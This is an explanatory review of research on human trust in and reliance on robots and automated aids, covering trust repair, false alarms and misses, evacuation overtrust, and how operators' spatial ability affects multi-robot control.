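Trust repair means restoring trust after a failure. Researchers have mostly borrowed repair methods from relationships between people. A robot can apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. An explanation can give the operator a good reason to give a failure less weight. For example, if smoke blinded the robot's sensors, the failure is weak evidence of how it will perform in clear air. Only later successes can confirm a promise. An apology alone contains no information about what the robot can do, but it may still change how people feel about it.

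Naderi and colleagues tested a robot's apology on 30 students at Virginia Tech. The four-legged robot, which had an arm and a small screen, did two jobs based on construction work, fetching foam bricks for a wall and counting the bricks left in a storage area. In each job the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed according to a script, showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in the 14-item trust scale after each step.

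In the delivery job, average trust rose from 65.3 out of 100 before the participants had worked with the robot to 76.5 after the success. It fell to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, regaining 44% of the loss. In the counting job, it fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after the failure and rose to 61.8 after the apology, regaining 38% of the loss. The scores hardly changed after a short pause for reflection.

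If the average scores are treated as values of a ÷ (a + b), a failure weighed only about 1.1 times as much as a success in the delivery job and 1.4 times as much in the counting job, compared with 3 times in the worked example. The formula can't explain the recovery, because trust rose by 8 or 9 points although the robot had not succeeded at anything in the meantime.

The individual items help explain this. After the apology in the delivery job, ratings of the robot's warmth, such as how friendly and pleasant it was, returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. The apology mainly made the robot more likeable, which doesn't help an operator decide whether to send it down another street.

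All the participants saw the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have recovered without it. Answering the same questions a second time might have raised the scores. The happy face also came together with the success, so their effects can't be separated. Naderi and colleagues compared the five participants with the most positive attitudes to robots with the five most negative. The apology had little effect on the optimists' trust and reduced the pessimists' trust further, but with such small groups this is only a hint that apologies can backfire.

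Earlier experiments also had mixed results. *Between Fear and Trust* cites a 2021 experiment in which people trusted a robot more, and were more willing to use it again, when it showed more positive emotion and apologised for its mistakes. In a 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert, which Kalluri reviews, none of the strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored trust after three violations. Esterwood and Robert also found that apologies worked better on people who thought robots were capable of emotion, and explanations on people who thought robots had intentions. Kalluri also cites a 2024 study by Tower and Brooks in which a robot that acknowledged a failure proactively kept 41% more trust than one that explained it only reactively.

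Restoring trust to its old level isn't always desirable. If a robot is no better than before, its failure was useful evidence, and an operator who had trusted it too much now has a more accurate view of it. A sad face that persuades the operator to ignore this evidence makes calibration worse. Explaining when the failure is likely to happen again is more useful, even if it leaves trust low for some tasks.

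### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt propose a different goal for teams in dangerous places, which they call satisficing, or "good enough", trust. The goal is for people to trust a robot enough for the task at hand, and whether they do can change during a mission even if the robot has done nothing wrong. Trust that is enough for searching an empty building may be too low once there are civilians inside.

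Webb and Hunt consider trust to have three components: capability, predictability and integrity. Integrity covers moral matters, such as whether a robot pursues priorities that conflict with the team's interests. In their example, a robot is watching a building when a civilian needs help to evacuate. They think the robot should ideally pass the decision to a person, because they regard value judgements as a human responsibility.

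The proposed process starts before the mission. Team members fill in a short trust survey and learn how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail. They also agree on the conditions under which people will take more control. During the mission, the system estimates trust from behaviour and other signals and compares it with what the task requires. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build it, or people can take over part of the task so that they need less trust. If trust is too high for what the robot can do, the system should reduce it.

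In the earlier numerical example, trust stood at 0.62 after the failure, and the operator would need to see twelve successes to repair it to 0.80. If the goal is sufficient trust instead, the team may be able to keep working at 0.62, with the robot continuing along open roads by itself and the operator approving every turn near a hostile area.

Webb and Hunt have tested only parts of the proposed framework, such as the movement measure. It depends on estimating trust during a mission, but the available measures often disagree. Someone also has to decide how much trust each task requires. Taking more control uses up attention, so an operator who steers one of eight robots by hand has less time for the other seven and may have to trust them more.

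## When do operators rely on a robot too much or too little?

An operator can trust a robot about as much as it deserves and still rely on it too much or too little, because reliance is a behaviour that depends on more than trust. For example, an operator who thinks highly of RoboLeader may still redraw its detours when the mission is quiet.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two ways operators get reliance wrong. Misuse is relying on a machine when the operator would do better not to, and disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped. We can't tell either from good judgement without knowing how well the machine works. For instance, the soldiers who left the SWORD robot unused may have been right, given its malfunctions.

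Complacency is a kind of misuse in which an operator checks a machine less than its error rate warrants. An operator who seldom checks a reliable robot may be using their time well. The RoboLeader users who opened fewer video thumbnails were complacent only if opening more of them would have been worth the time.

### What false alarms and misses do

Many aids alert operators to something, such as a target or an engine fault. Joachim Meyer divided dependence on such an aid into compliance, which is acting when it raises an alert, and reliance, which in this narrower sense means taking no precautions while it is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, because operators learn that alerts are often wrong (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses should weaken reliance, because operators learn that the aid can fail to detect a problem, so they keep checking for themselves and neglect other work.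 If compliance and reliance are independent, each kind of error should weaken only one of them.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no diagnostic aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids rated 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid made three false alarms and one miss, while the miss-prone aid made three misses and one false alarm.

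When the pilots were busy, those with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges 4 seconds after an alert, about as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, then checked the gauges for roughly seven seconds longer than those with the perfect aid before responding. In quieter periods, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no aid. These results fit Meyer's model. But pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid also watched the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect aid (11.3% of the time against 5.7%), although their aid missed only one failure, so false alarms seem to have weakened reliance as well.

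Dixon and Wickens found a similar pattern in another drone experiment, published in 2006. More misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. But their measure of how well pilots did their other work was too crude to confirm this, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley ran a more sensitive test, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007).

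Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target and were also given a gauge that was hard to read. Eight worked without an aid, and each of the others had one that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. In 80 half-minute trials, 40 of which contained a failure, the false-alarm-prone aid announced every failure but also gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid announced only eight failures and never gave a false alarm.

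Misses did not reduce compliance. After a true alert, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.41 for the perfect aid and 1.69 for the false-alarm-prone one. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse on the joystick task than those with the perfect aid even before any alert had sounded, when they could safely have ignored the gauge because their aid never missed a failure.

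Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The frequent alerts may have disrupted the joystick task. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's general opinion of an aid. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. Looking early would make some sense, since an alert came in 72 of the 80 trials, but it didn't make their responses faster.

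The student experiment is good evidence against complete independence, but it doesn't show that false alarms are always worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. Their aid warned of nearby aircraft on a collision course. Its errors were evenly split between false alarms and misses in the first experiment, but in the second it made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots in the second experiment recognised conflicts more accurately and flew better. Different people took part in each experiment, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy. But about 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were true, compared with 56% for the false-alarm-prone aid in the student experiment. Operators may tolerate false alarms as long as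 most alerts are real.

Operators may also tolerate false alarms when checking is easy. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), gave each of 60 students one of four equally sensitive aids that differed in their mix of false alarms and misses. The students responded to about 97% of alerts whatever the mix, probably because checking took only a click and a glance. The Army's experiment with false-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids suggested that an operator's attentional control also matters.

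### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

An aid can be accurate and still give mostly false alerts if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 images and 10 of them show a target. Its aid catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other images. On average, the results look like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No target | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
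| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 alerts are right, or about 15%. This share is the aid's positive predictive value, and it depends on how common targets are as well as on the aid. If 100 of the 1,000 images showed targets, the same aid would give 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, and 67% of its alerts would be right. An operator who learned to take alerts seriously in a dangerous district could therefore be too compliant with the same aid in a quiet one.

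Whether an operator should check an alert depends on how long the check takes and how bad it would be to miss a target. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking all the alerts takes 29 minutes and finds nine targets. This is worthwhile if missing a target is more than 6.5 times as bad as taking 30 seconds away from other work (58.5 ÷ 9 = 6.5). Missing a roadside bomb is easily that bad, but missing a parked lorry of minor interest may not be, particularly if another robot is about to drive into a hostile area. Ignoring the alert in that case is not disuse.

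The same reasoning applies to images without an alert. Checking all 941.5 of them would take almost eight hours and find one target. Skipping them is usually sensible, but if the missed target could kill someone, it may be worth having another person or a different sensor search them.

Designers can reduce false alarms by making the aid stricter, but it will then miss more targets. If a stricter setting catches 70% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other images, it gives 7 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so 41% of its alerts are right. Compared with the original setting, it misses two more targets but avoids about 40 false alarms. If operators follow up every alert, the stricter setting is better only when a miss does less harm than about 20 false alarms.

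According to Wickens and Colcombe, designers typically assume that misses are worse than false alarms and choose a lenient setting. That setting catches more targets by itself, but operators may not follow up every alert. If its false alarms led them to ignore half of its alerts at random, they would find 4.5 targets on average, compared with 7 if they used the stricter setting and followed up every alert.

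### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid has to be about 70% reliable before it does more good than harm. Reliability here is the share of all cases, both events and non-events, that the aid judges correctly. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

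A poor aid can do harm even when people can see the raw information and are free to ignore the aid, as they were in these studies. People sometimes keep depending on an aid when they would do better without it, and distrust does harm as well. In the eye-tracking experiment, busy pilots detected 92% of system failures without an aid, 58% with the miss-prone aid, and only 42% with the false-alarm-prone aid.

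Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies. They also measured the size of each effect, whereas Wickens and Dixon had scored only its direction and significance. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they found a similar crossover point of 65%, but with a much wider confidence interval, from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found any harm, and without them no crossover point could be calculated. Both came from the same research group and used very similar flying tasks.

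The individual results also vary too much to support a general cut-off. In one visual search task, an aid that was 67% reliable helped a great deal, whereas drone pilots with an 80% reliable aid did slightly worse than pilots with none. The 70% figure probably applies more to busy people flying simulated aircraft than to users of aids in general.

Another problem is that overall reliability depends heavily on the number of easy non-events. The aid in the image example is 95% reliable, although 85% of its alerts are false. A broken aid that never raised an alert would be 99% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a program that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts. It passed the 65% mark if they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, and failed if they counted none. To judge whether an aid is worth having, a designer should compare operators' performance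 with and without it, at the rate of targets they will meet in practice.

### Following a robot out of a fire

Striking evidence of over-reliance comes from an experiment at Georgia Tech by Paul Robinette and his colleagues, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, it took some volunteers into the wrong room first and drove around in a circle twice. While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot then directed the volunteer towards an exit at the back of the building instead of a doorway marked with exit signs.

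All 26 volunteers followed the robot, even though half had watched it perform poorly minutes earlier. The researchers then tested other kinds of failure on a few more people. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. In one of the later trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

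All thirteen volunteers followed the robot. That is a small sample, but even if the true rate were only 80%, most people would follow a robot that had just failed. Their reasons are less clear. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. Volunteers may also have assumed that an emergency robot knew where the fire was, or that a university would not lead them into danger. The robot's trouble finding a conference room was also not evidence that it would be bad at finding exits.

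An online version gave the opposite result. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two experiments, with 106 and 129 participants. Participants had to get out of a virtual maze quickly, either to earn a bonus or to "survive", and could choose to have a robot guide them. They then did the same in a second maze. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot had guided people badly, and most of those who no longer trusted it chose to go without it.

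The two set-ups differ in several ways. The maze had no smoke or alarm, its users decided whether to use the robot before they set off, and the robot had already failed at the task they would be giving it. Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that findings from simulated evacuations need support from realistic ones, because people behave differently when they feel threatened. This also applies to much of the research on robot operators, since most of it takes place in simulators where nobody is in danger.

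Later work has replicated part of the 2016 result. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 112 people in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. This confirms that people readily follow a robot during what seems to be a real alarm, but the experiment did not test whether they would follow one that had just failed. Wagner was also part of this team. In his 2021 review, he knew of only one evacuation experiment by an outside group that used a physical robot to guide people, and that robot influenced only about 12% of them.

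Robinette and colleagues point out that an evacuee can't take control of the robot and has to choose between its guidance and their own intuition. An operator, by contrast, can usually stop the robot, ask for another camera view or steer it by hand. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the people a rescue robot is supposed to help than about the person supervising it.

### Noticing that a robot has become less reliable

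Operators have to notice that something is wrong before they can adjust their reliance, and this can take a long time. While preparing the maze experiments, Robinette and colleagues tried out several kinds of robot failure and dropped four because participants did not recognise them or took too long to do so. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall near the exit, and participants didn't understand that it was stuck.

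People who know that reliability may change can make the opposite mistake and judge too early. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. The arm put 25%, 50% or 75% of the objects into the correct bin. Once a student felt sure of this rate, it either changed or stayed the same. The student then watched until they felt sure again, and reported whether the rate had risen, fallen or not changed.

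The students were right 67% of the time when reliability had changed by 50 percentage points and 48% of the time when it had changed by 25. When reliability had not changed, they were right only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing among the three answers. They typically decided after watching the arm sort five to seven more objects. Furuya and colleagues calculate that counting successes over six attempts would detect a rise from 50% to 75% in 83% of cases, whereas the students detected it in 50%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of counting, because it would also report a rise in 34% of cases in which reliability had stayed at 50%. Still, students who watched for longer were right more often.

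A robot that fails as often as this arm would not stay in service for long, and lower error rates are much harder to judge. A robot that fails once in ten attempts has a 48% chance of completing seven without an error, and one that fails once in a hundred has a 93% chance. An operator who sees seven attempts without an error therefore learns very little about which of the two robots they have, and the people in this experiment were usually ready to decide by then.

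Infrequent checks make the problem worse. If a robot makes an error in 1% of its tasks and the operator checks one task in ten, the operator will see an average of one error per thousand tasks. Furuya and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people who monitor a machine poorly also perceive it as more reliable. Complacency can thus sustain itself, because operators who rarely check see few errors that would prompt them to check more often.

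Operators may be badly prepared for the first failure after a system has worked well for a long time. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two forms that such a failure can take when an aid gives advice. The aid may give wrong advice, which the operator follows (automation bias), or it may give no advice when it should, and the operator fails to notice (complacency). For RoboLeader, wrong advice would be a detour through a hostile area, and missing advice would be no detour when a road had closed. Asking operators to approve every suggestion gives them a chance to catch wrong advice, but doesn't help them notice when advice is missing.

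### Can a machine help people to rely on it correctly?

A likelihood alarm shows how likely each alert is to be correct, which helps operators judge which ones to take seriously. In the image example, the aid could do this by combining the two settings. It could give a strong alert for the roughly 17 images that pass the stricter test, 41% of which show a target, and a weak alert for the 42 that pass only the lenient test, 5% of which show one. A busy operator could then check the strong alerts at once and leave the weak ones for later.

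Tests of likelihood alarms have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which a likelihood alarm helped people respond to alerts during a difficult steering task but did not improve their steering. In a 2002 experiment by St. John and Manes, likelihood information made people more accurate at a visual search, but they had no other task to do.

Wickens and Colcombe compared an ordinary alarm with a likelihood alarm, which adds a "maybe" level, and found no general benefit from the extra level in two experiments. In the first, pilots flew slightly worse with the likelihood alarm. In the second, pilots using it recognised conflicts less accurately when the flying was difficult. Each experiment had 12 pilots, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but the results suggest that interpreting an extra level takes attention that a busy operator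 may not have.

People can also underuse a good aid even when it states how certain it is. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had to decide whether a signal was present, and an aid gave them its own judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if its errors were evenly split between false alarms and misses. Participants used it so poorly that their results were close to those predicted by the least efficient of the researchers' models for combining two judgements. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

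After the evacuation experiment, Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. Telling operators which type of error to expect doesn't seem to be enough. The pilots in the eye-tracking experiment and the students with the joystick knew whether their aid was prone to false alarms or to misses, but those with false-alarm-prone aids still watched the gauges more than they needed to.

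Knowing the conditions in which a machine fails should be more useful than knowing only its overall reliability. For example, an aid that is right 98% of the time in clear air and 58% of the time in smoke would be 90% reliable overall if a fifth of its images contained smoke. An operator who knew about the smoke could check only that fifth and still cover 84% of the errors, whereas the 90% figure alone would give no reason to check one image rather than another. None of these experiments tested such a warning, so its benefit for real operators remains a reasonable guess.

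Operators cannot use this shortcut when an agent's errors follow no visible pattern. They can still estimate how often it goes wrong by checking a random sample of its work, but the sample must be large if errors are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one task in a hundred goes wrong, an operator would have to check about 300 tasks and find no errors.

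## How much does an operator's spatial ability matter?

To check what a robot has found, an operator has to work out where its camera is pointing. Suppose a robot is driving south along a street and its camera shows an armed man on the left. East is to the left when facing south, so the man is on the east side of the street. On a map with north at the top, the operator has to mark him to the right of the street, even though he appears on the left of the picture.

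Spatial ability is the skill of picturing, rotating and relating objects and viewpoints in the mind. People with more of it tend to make fewer mistakes with robots, but the size of the advantage depends a lot on which test researchers use to measure spatial ability and on how much the display leaves the operator to work out.

### From the camera picture to the map

A computer can do the conversion with a simple sum. Measure compass directions in degrees clockwise from north, so that east is 90, south is 180 and west is 270, and count angles to the right as positive and angles to the left as negative:

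direction of target = robot's heading + camera's angle to the robot + target's angle in the picture

If the robot heads south with its camera pointing straight ahead and the man is 30 degrees left of centre in the picture, his bearing is 180 + 0 − 30 = 150 degrees, which is ahead of the robot and to the east. If the camera is instead turned 90 degrees to the left, a man in the centre of the picture is at 180 − 90 + 0 = 90 degrees, or due east. Left in the picture reliably matches left on the map only when the camera points north.

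*Effects of Spatial Ability on Multi-robot Control Tasks* (Chien, Wang and Lewis, 2011) lists the steps an operator takes to mark a disaster victim who appears in one robot's video. The operator finds that robot on the map by its colour and number, works out which way it is facing, and matches landmarks in the video to shapes on the map. If that fails, the operator may drive the robot a little to see which way it moves. The operator then estimates how far away the victim is and checks whether a nearby mark already represents the same person.

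With several robots, the operator has to repeat these steps after every switch, because each robot faces a different way. One remedy is a track-up map, which turns so that the robot's heading is always at the top, but a single map can match only one robot's heading at a time. Chien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which track-up maps were better for local navigation and north-up maps were better for keeping an overview.

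Another remedy is to make it easier for operators to feel which way the camera is pointing. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation*, Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026) had 17 people in virtual-reality headsets guide a four-legged robot through a real maze and photograph symbols on its walls. When people turned the camera by turning their heads, they finished faster, touched the walls less and reported a lower workload than when they used a joystick. Feeling the camera's direction may have helped, but they also switched less often between the robot's two cameras, which may explain part of the improvement.

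### What the tests measure

In the cube comparison test, people see two drawings of a cube with marks on its faces and decide whether they could show the same cube after a turn. The version in the Army's experiments has 21 pairs and a three-minute limit, and the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. The Mental Rotation Test is similar but uses more complicated figures made of small blocks, and people pick out the drawings that show the same figure from another angle.

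The spatial orientation test is much closer to an operator's job. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) describe a 32-question version in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*. Half the screen shows a map with an aeroplane on it, and the other half shows the pilot's view of a building surrounded by four car parks. People use the map to see which way the plane is flying, then say whether the car park with a dot in it is to the north, south, east or west. The score is the average response time divided by the number of correct answers, so a lower score is better.

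Chien and colleagues use a different test that they also call a spatial orientation test. People look at a drawing of seven objects, imagine standing at one of them and facing another, and draw the direction of a third. They have five minutes for twelve questions, and the score depends on how many degrees their answers are off.

The cube and block tests involve mental rotation, in which people imagine an object turning while they stay put. The two orientation tests involve perspective taking, in which people imagine being somewhere else. Both can lead to the same view, since turning an object to the left can show the same side as walking around it to the right. Negen (2025), in *Mental rotation, perspective taking, and performance profiling*, tested the distinction by giving 20 people both tasks with the same pictures. They imagined either that a block figure turned or that they moved around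 it, and then said whether they would see a green square on it.

People took longer to mentally rotate a figure the further it had to turn, as Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found in their original experiment. But when people imagined moving themselves, they were most accurate at 60 degrees and less accurate at 30, which is hard to explain if the mind simply rotates the scene step by step. A second experiment confirmed that the two patterns differ in shape. Negen also cites earlier evidence that the two tasks tend to activate different brain areas and that their scores form separate groups in statistical analyses.

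No test isolates one of these skills perfectly, because people can find other ways to answer. In the aeroplane test, for example, someone might learn the rule "if the plane flies south, swap left and right" instead of imagining themselves in the cockpit. Still, someone can be good at one kind of test and ordinary at the other. Among Wright and colleagues' participants, scoring in the top half on the cube test was not significantly related to scoring in the top half on the orientation test, although 30 people were too few to detect anything but a fairly strong relationship.

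### Steering through a maze and marking victims

*The Effects of Operator Spatial Perception and Sensory Feedback on Human-Robot Teleoperation* (Lathan and Tracey, 2002) reports an early and much-cited experiment on robot operators. People took two tests of spatial recognition and two of spatial manipulation, then steered a remote robot through a maze. Those with higher combined scores steered better. According to Wright and colleagues, they were faster and made fewer errors. Different combinations of visual, sound and vibration feedback made no significant difference on average, but their effect varied with the operator's spatial ability. Because the four tests went into one score, we can't tell from the main result which spatial skill was useful.

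Chien and colleagues used only the perspective-taking test and reanalysed two experiments on simulated search and rescue. In one, 60 people worked in pairs, and each pair searched for victims with 24 robots for 25 minutes. Some pairs divided the robots equally and others shared all of them. People with better test scores reported a lower workload (r = −0.36), and pairs with better scores deleted fewer of their own marks (r = −0.37). These pairs' marks also tended to be closer to the victims' real positions, but this correlation was not significant (r = −0.32, p = 0.093).

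In the other experiment, 30 people each searched with 12 robots, once with live video and once with a queue of still images taken from the video. With live video, people with better scores made fewer false marks, meaning marks more than two metres from any victim or second marks for the same victim (r = −0.41). Most mistakes were duplicate marks or reversals, in which people confused left with right or front with back. The operator in the opening example would make a reversal if they marked the armed man on the west side of the street.

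These correlations are moderate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation associated with the test score, which here is about 13% for perceived workload and 17% for false marks. The rest has other causes, including luck. Chien and colleagues report no correlation with the number of victims found, which might matter more in a real rescue than marking accuracy or perceived workload.

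### Three levels of autonomy

Wright and colleagues tested whether spatial ability still matters when an agent takes over some of the work. Thirty people from the Orlando area (average age about 25) each commanded a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. They had to keep the three at set distances apart, change the route when a threat or obstacle came up, and watch for armed civilians and armed vehicles all around their own vehicle.

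Everyone did three missions, each with a different level of autonomy. In the manual mission they did everything themselves. In the semi-autonomous one, RoboLeader kept the vehicles at the right distances. In the "fully autonomous" one it also proposed new routes, though the operator still had to approve them. Wright and colleagues varied which level came first. The averages were:

| | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
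|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Harmless people or vehicles reported | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

People detected significantly more targets with either form of help than without it. Workload fell significantly at each step. Situation awareness and mistaken reports did not differ significantly overall.

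Eye tracking suggests that the help worked by letting people look less at the map and more at the central forward view. In the manual mission, people spent 37% of their time looking at the map, where they managed the spacing and the route, and 26% looking at the forward view. When RoboLeader took over the spacing, map time fell to 19% and forward-view time rose to 36%. Automating route planning too changed these figures by less than a percentage point. Nearly all the benefit for target detection therefore came from automating the spacing, while the route planner mainly made the work feel easier.

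### One spatial test mattered and the other did not

Wright and colleagues split the participants at the median score on each spatial test. In the manual mission, participants in the top half on the orientation test answered 84.0% of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 57.4% for the bottom half. RoboLeader helped the bottom half but did not appear to help the top half, and this interaction was significant (p = 0.028).

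Orientation test score and level of autonomy also had a significant interaction effect on target detection (p = 0.030). People who scored lower on the test detected more targets with each increase in autonomy. Those who scored higher improved the most when RoboLeader handled only the spacing, then fell back to about the same level as the lower scorers when it also planned the routes.

People with high and low scores on the cube comparison test did not differ significantly in targets detected (p = 0.598) or situation awareness (p = 0.971), and the effect of autonomy on these outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.881 and 0.672). When Wright and colleagues used the orientation test to measure spatial ability in the same people on the same missions, they found a large effect on awareness. They would have missed this effect if they had given only the cube test.

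This makes sense if operators mainly need perspective taking. The orientation test and the job both require converting a heading on a map and a view through a window into a compass direction. People who did well on the test also looked more often at the video from the unmanned ground vehicle, which drove about 50 metres ahead. That video is useful only to someone who can relate it to what is around their own vehicle. The simulator automatically placed detected targets on the map, so spotting them required less of this conversion than knowing where everything was.

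But the orientation result needs replication. The experiment covered four traits (the two spatial tests, attentional control and gaming) and four main outcomes, so there were sixteen possible interactions. If none were real, 0.8 on average would still be significant at the 5% level, so two p-values of about 0.03 are not strong evidence. Another problem is that the scoring rewards speed, so the better-scoring half may have included people who were quick at everything, not just at spatial tasks.

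### The abstract and the results disagree

In the abstract, Wright and colleagues attribute these effects to "spatial ability" in general, although only one of their two spatial tests showed them. They also write that people with high attentional control benefited from increasing autonomy, while those with low attentional control did not. The results do not support this version, which is the only one many readers of a 126-page report will see.

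Both attentional-control groups reported about the same drop in workload when RoboLeader took over more of the work, with no sign of an interaction between autonomy and attentional control (p = 0.860). The interaction was also not significant for pupil size, another sign of mental effort (p = 0.106).

The claim seems to rest on the pupil data. As autonomy increased, the pupils of people with high attentional control became smaller, while those of people with low attentional control stayed about the same. Wright and colleagues suggest that people with low attentional control were already working at full capacity. Even if the pattern is real, smaller pupils are doubtful evidence of a benefit, because they can also mean that people have lost interest. Wright and colleagues note that people with high attentional control made the least effort at the highest level of autonomy but did not perform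 better.

### What the 2026 studies add

In the largest of the recent experiments, Leins, Fischer and colleagues (2026, *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality*) had 71 people program a robot arm to pick up a workpiece and put it down somewhere else. Half used the manufacturer's control panel with instructions on a tablet. The others wore a headset that showed the same controls, arrows on the arm's joints, and the programmed path in the air.

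Across both groups, people with higher Mental Rotation Test scores found the system easier to use and felt they spent less of their effort coping with the interface. Mental rotation may be more useful here than it was for the convoy, because the person stands beside the arm and has to picture how its parts will turn. The headset did not significantly improve average ratings of usability or mental load.

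In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) studied eight pairs of people in a simulated nuclear power plant. One person flew a drone that could detect radiation, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. Together they had to shut off a radiation source and bring a rescue dummy to safety. Pairs with more "spatial/gaming skill" had fewer collisions (r = −0.81), and skilled operators showed fewer spikes in skin conductance, which are a sign of stress. Skill did not significantly predict workload ratings (r = −0.16), blink rate (r = −0.08) or completion time (r = −0.38).

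The positive result and the null results provide little evidence about spatial ability. The methods section describes a question about weekly hours of gaming and joystick use but no spatial test, so the skill measure may mostly reflect gaming. The estimates are also very imprecise because there were only eight pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with collisions runs from about −0.96 to −0.25. For completion time it runs from −0.86 to 0.44, so skilled pairs could be much faster or slower than less skilled ones.

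The working arrangement had a much clearer effect than spatial ability and, unlike spatial ability, an employer can change it before a mission. Every pair tried all three set-ups. When they sat together and shared a display with both robots' cameras and three fixed cameras, they averaged 0.9 collisions and scored 91% on situation awareness. When they shared the display but sat apart, they averaged 3.0 collisions and scored 80%. When they sat together but each saw only their own robot's video, they averaged 3.3 collisions and scored 69%.

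Lin, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints*, gave 18 people a ten-question mental rotation test before they steered a two-armed robot through household tasks such as delivering medicine bottles. They report no result for the test, so the study provides no evidence on whether spatial ability matters. If researchers tend to leave out a spatial test when it predicts nothing, the published correlations will be too high on average.

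### Does automation narrow the gap between operators?

Wright and colleagues conclude that automation can bring people with low spatial ability close to the level of those with high ability, and cite a 2009 experiment by Chen and Terrence with a similar result. Several other studies point the same way. In each of them, the link between a spatial test and an outcome was weaker when people had help:

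| | Outcome | Correlation without help | Correlation with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and colleagues | False marks | −0.41 (live video) | −0.35 (image queue) |
| Leins and colleagues | Usability rating | 0.48 (control panel) | 0.27 (headset) |

*Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* (2025) reports a similar pattern among sonar operators. When trainees were not facing the same way as their ship, those with better mental rotation scores tended to interpret the sonar more accurately in the final test (r = 0.32, 65 people). Among the 38 who trained with the help of a visual overlay, the correlation on such trials was 0.20 and not significant.

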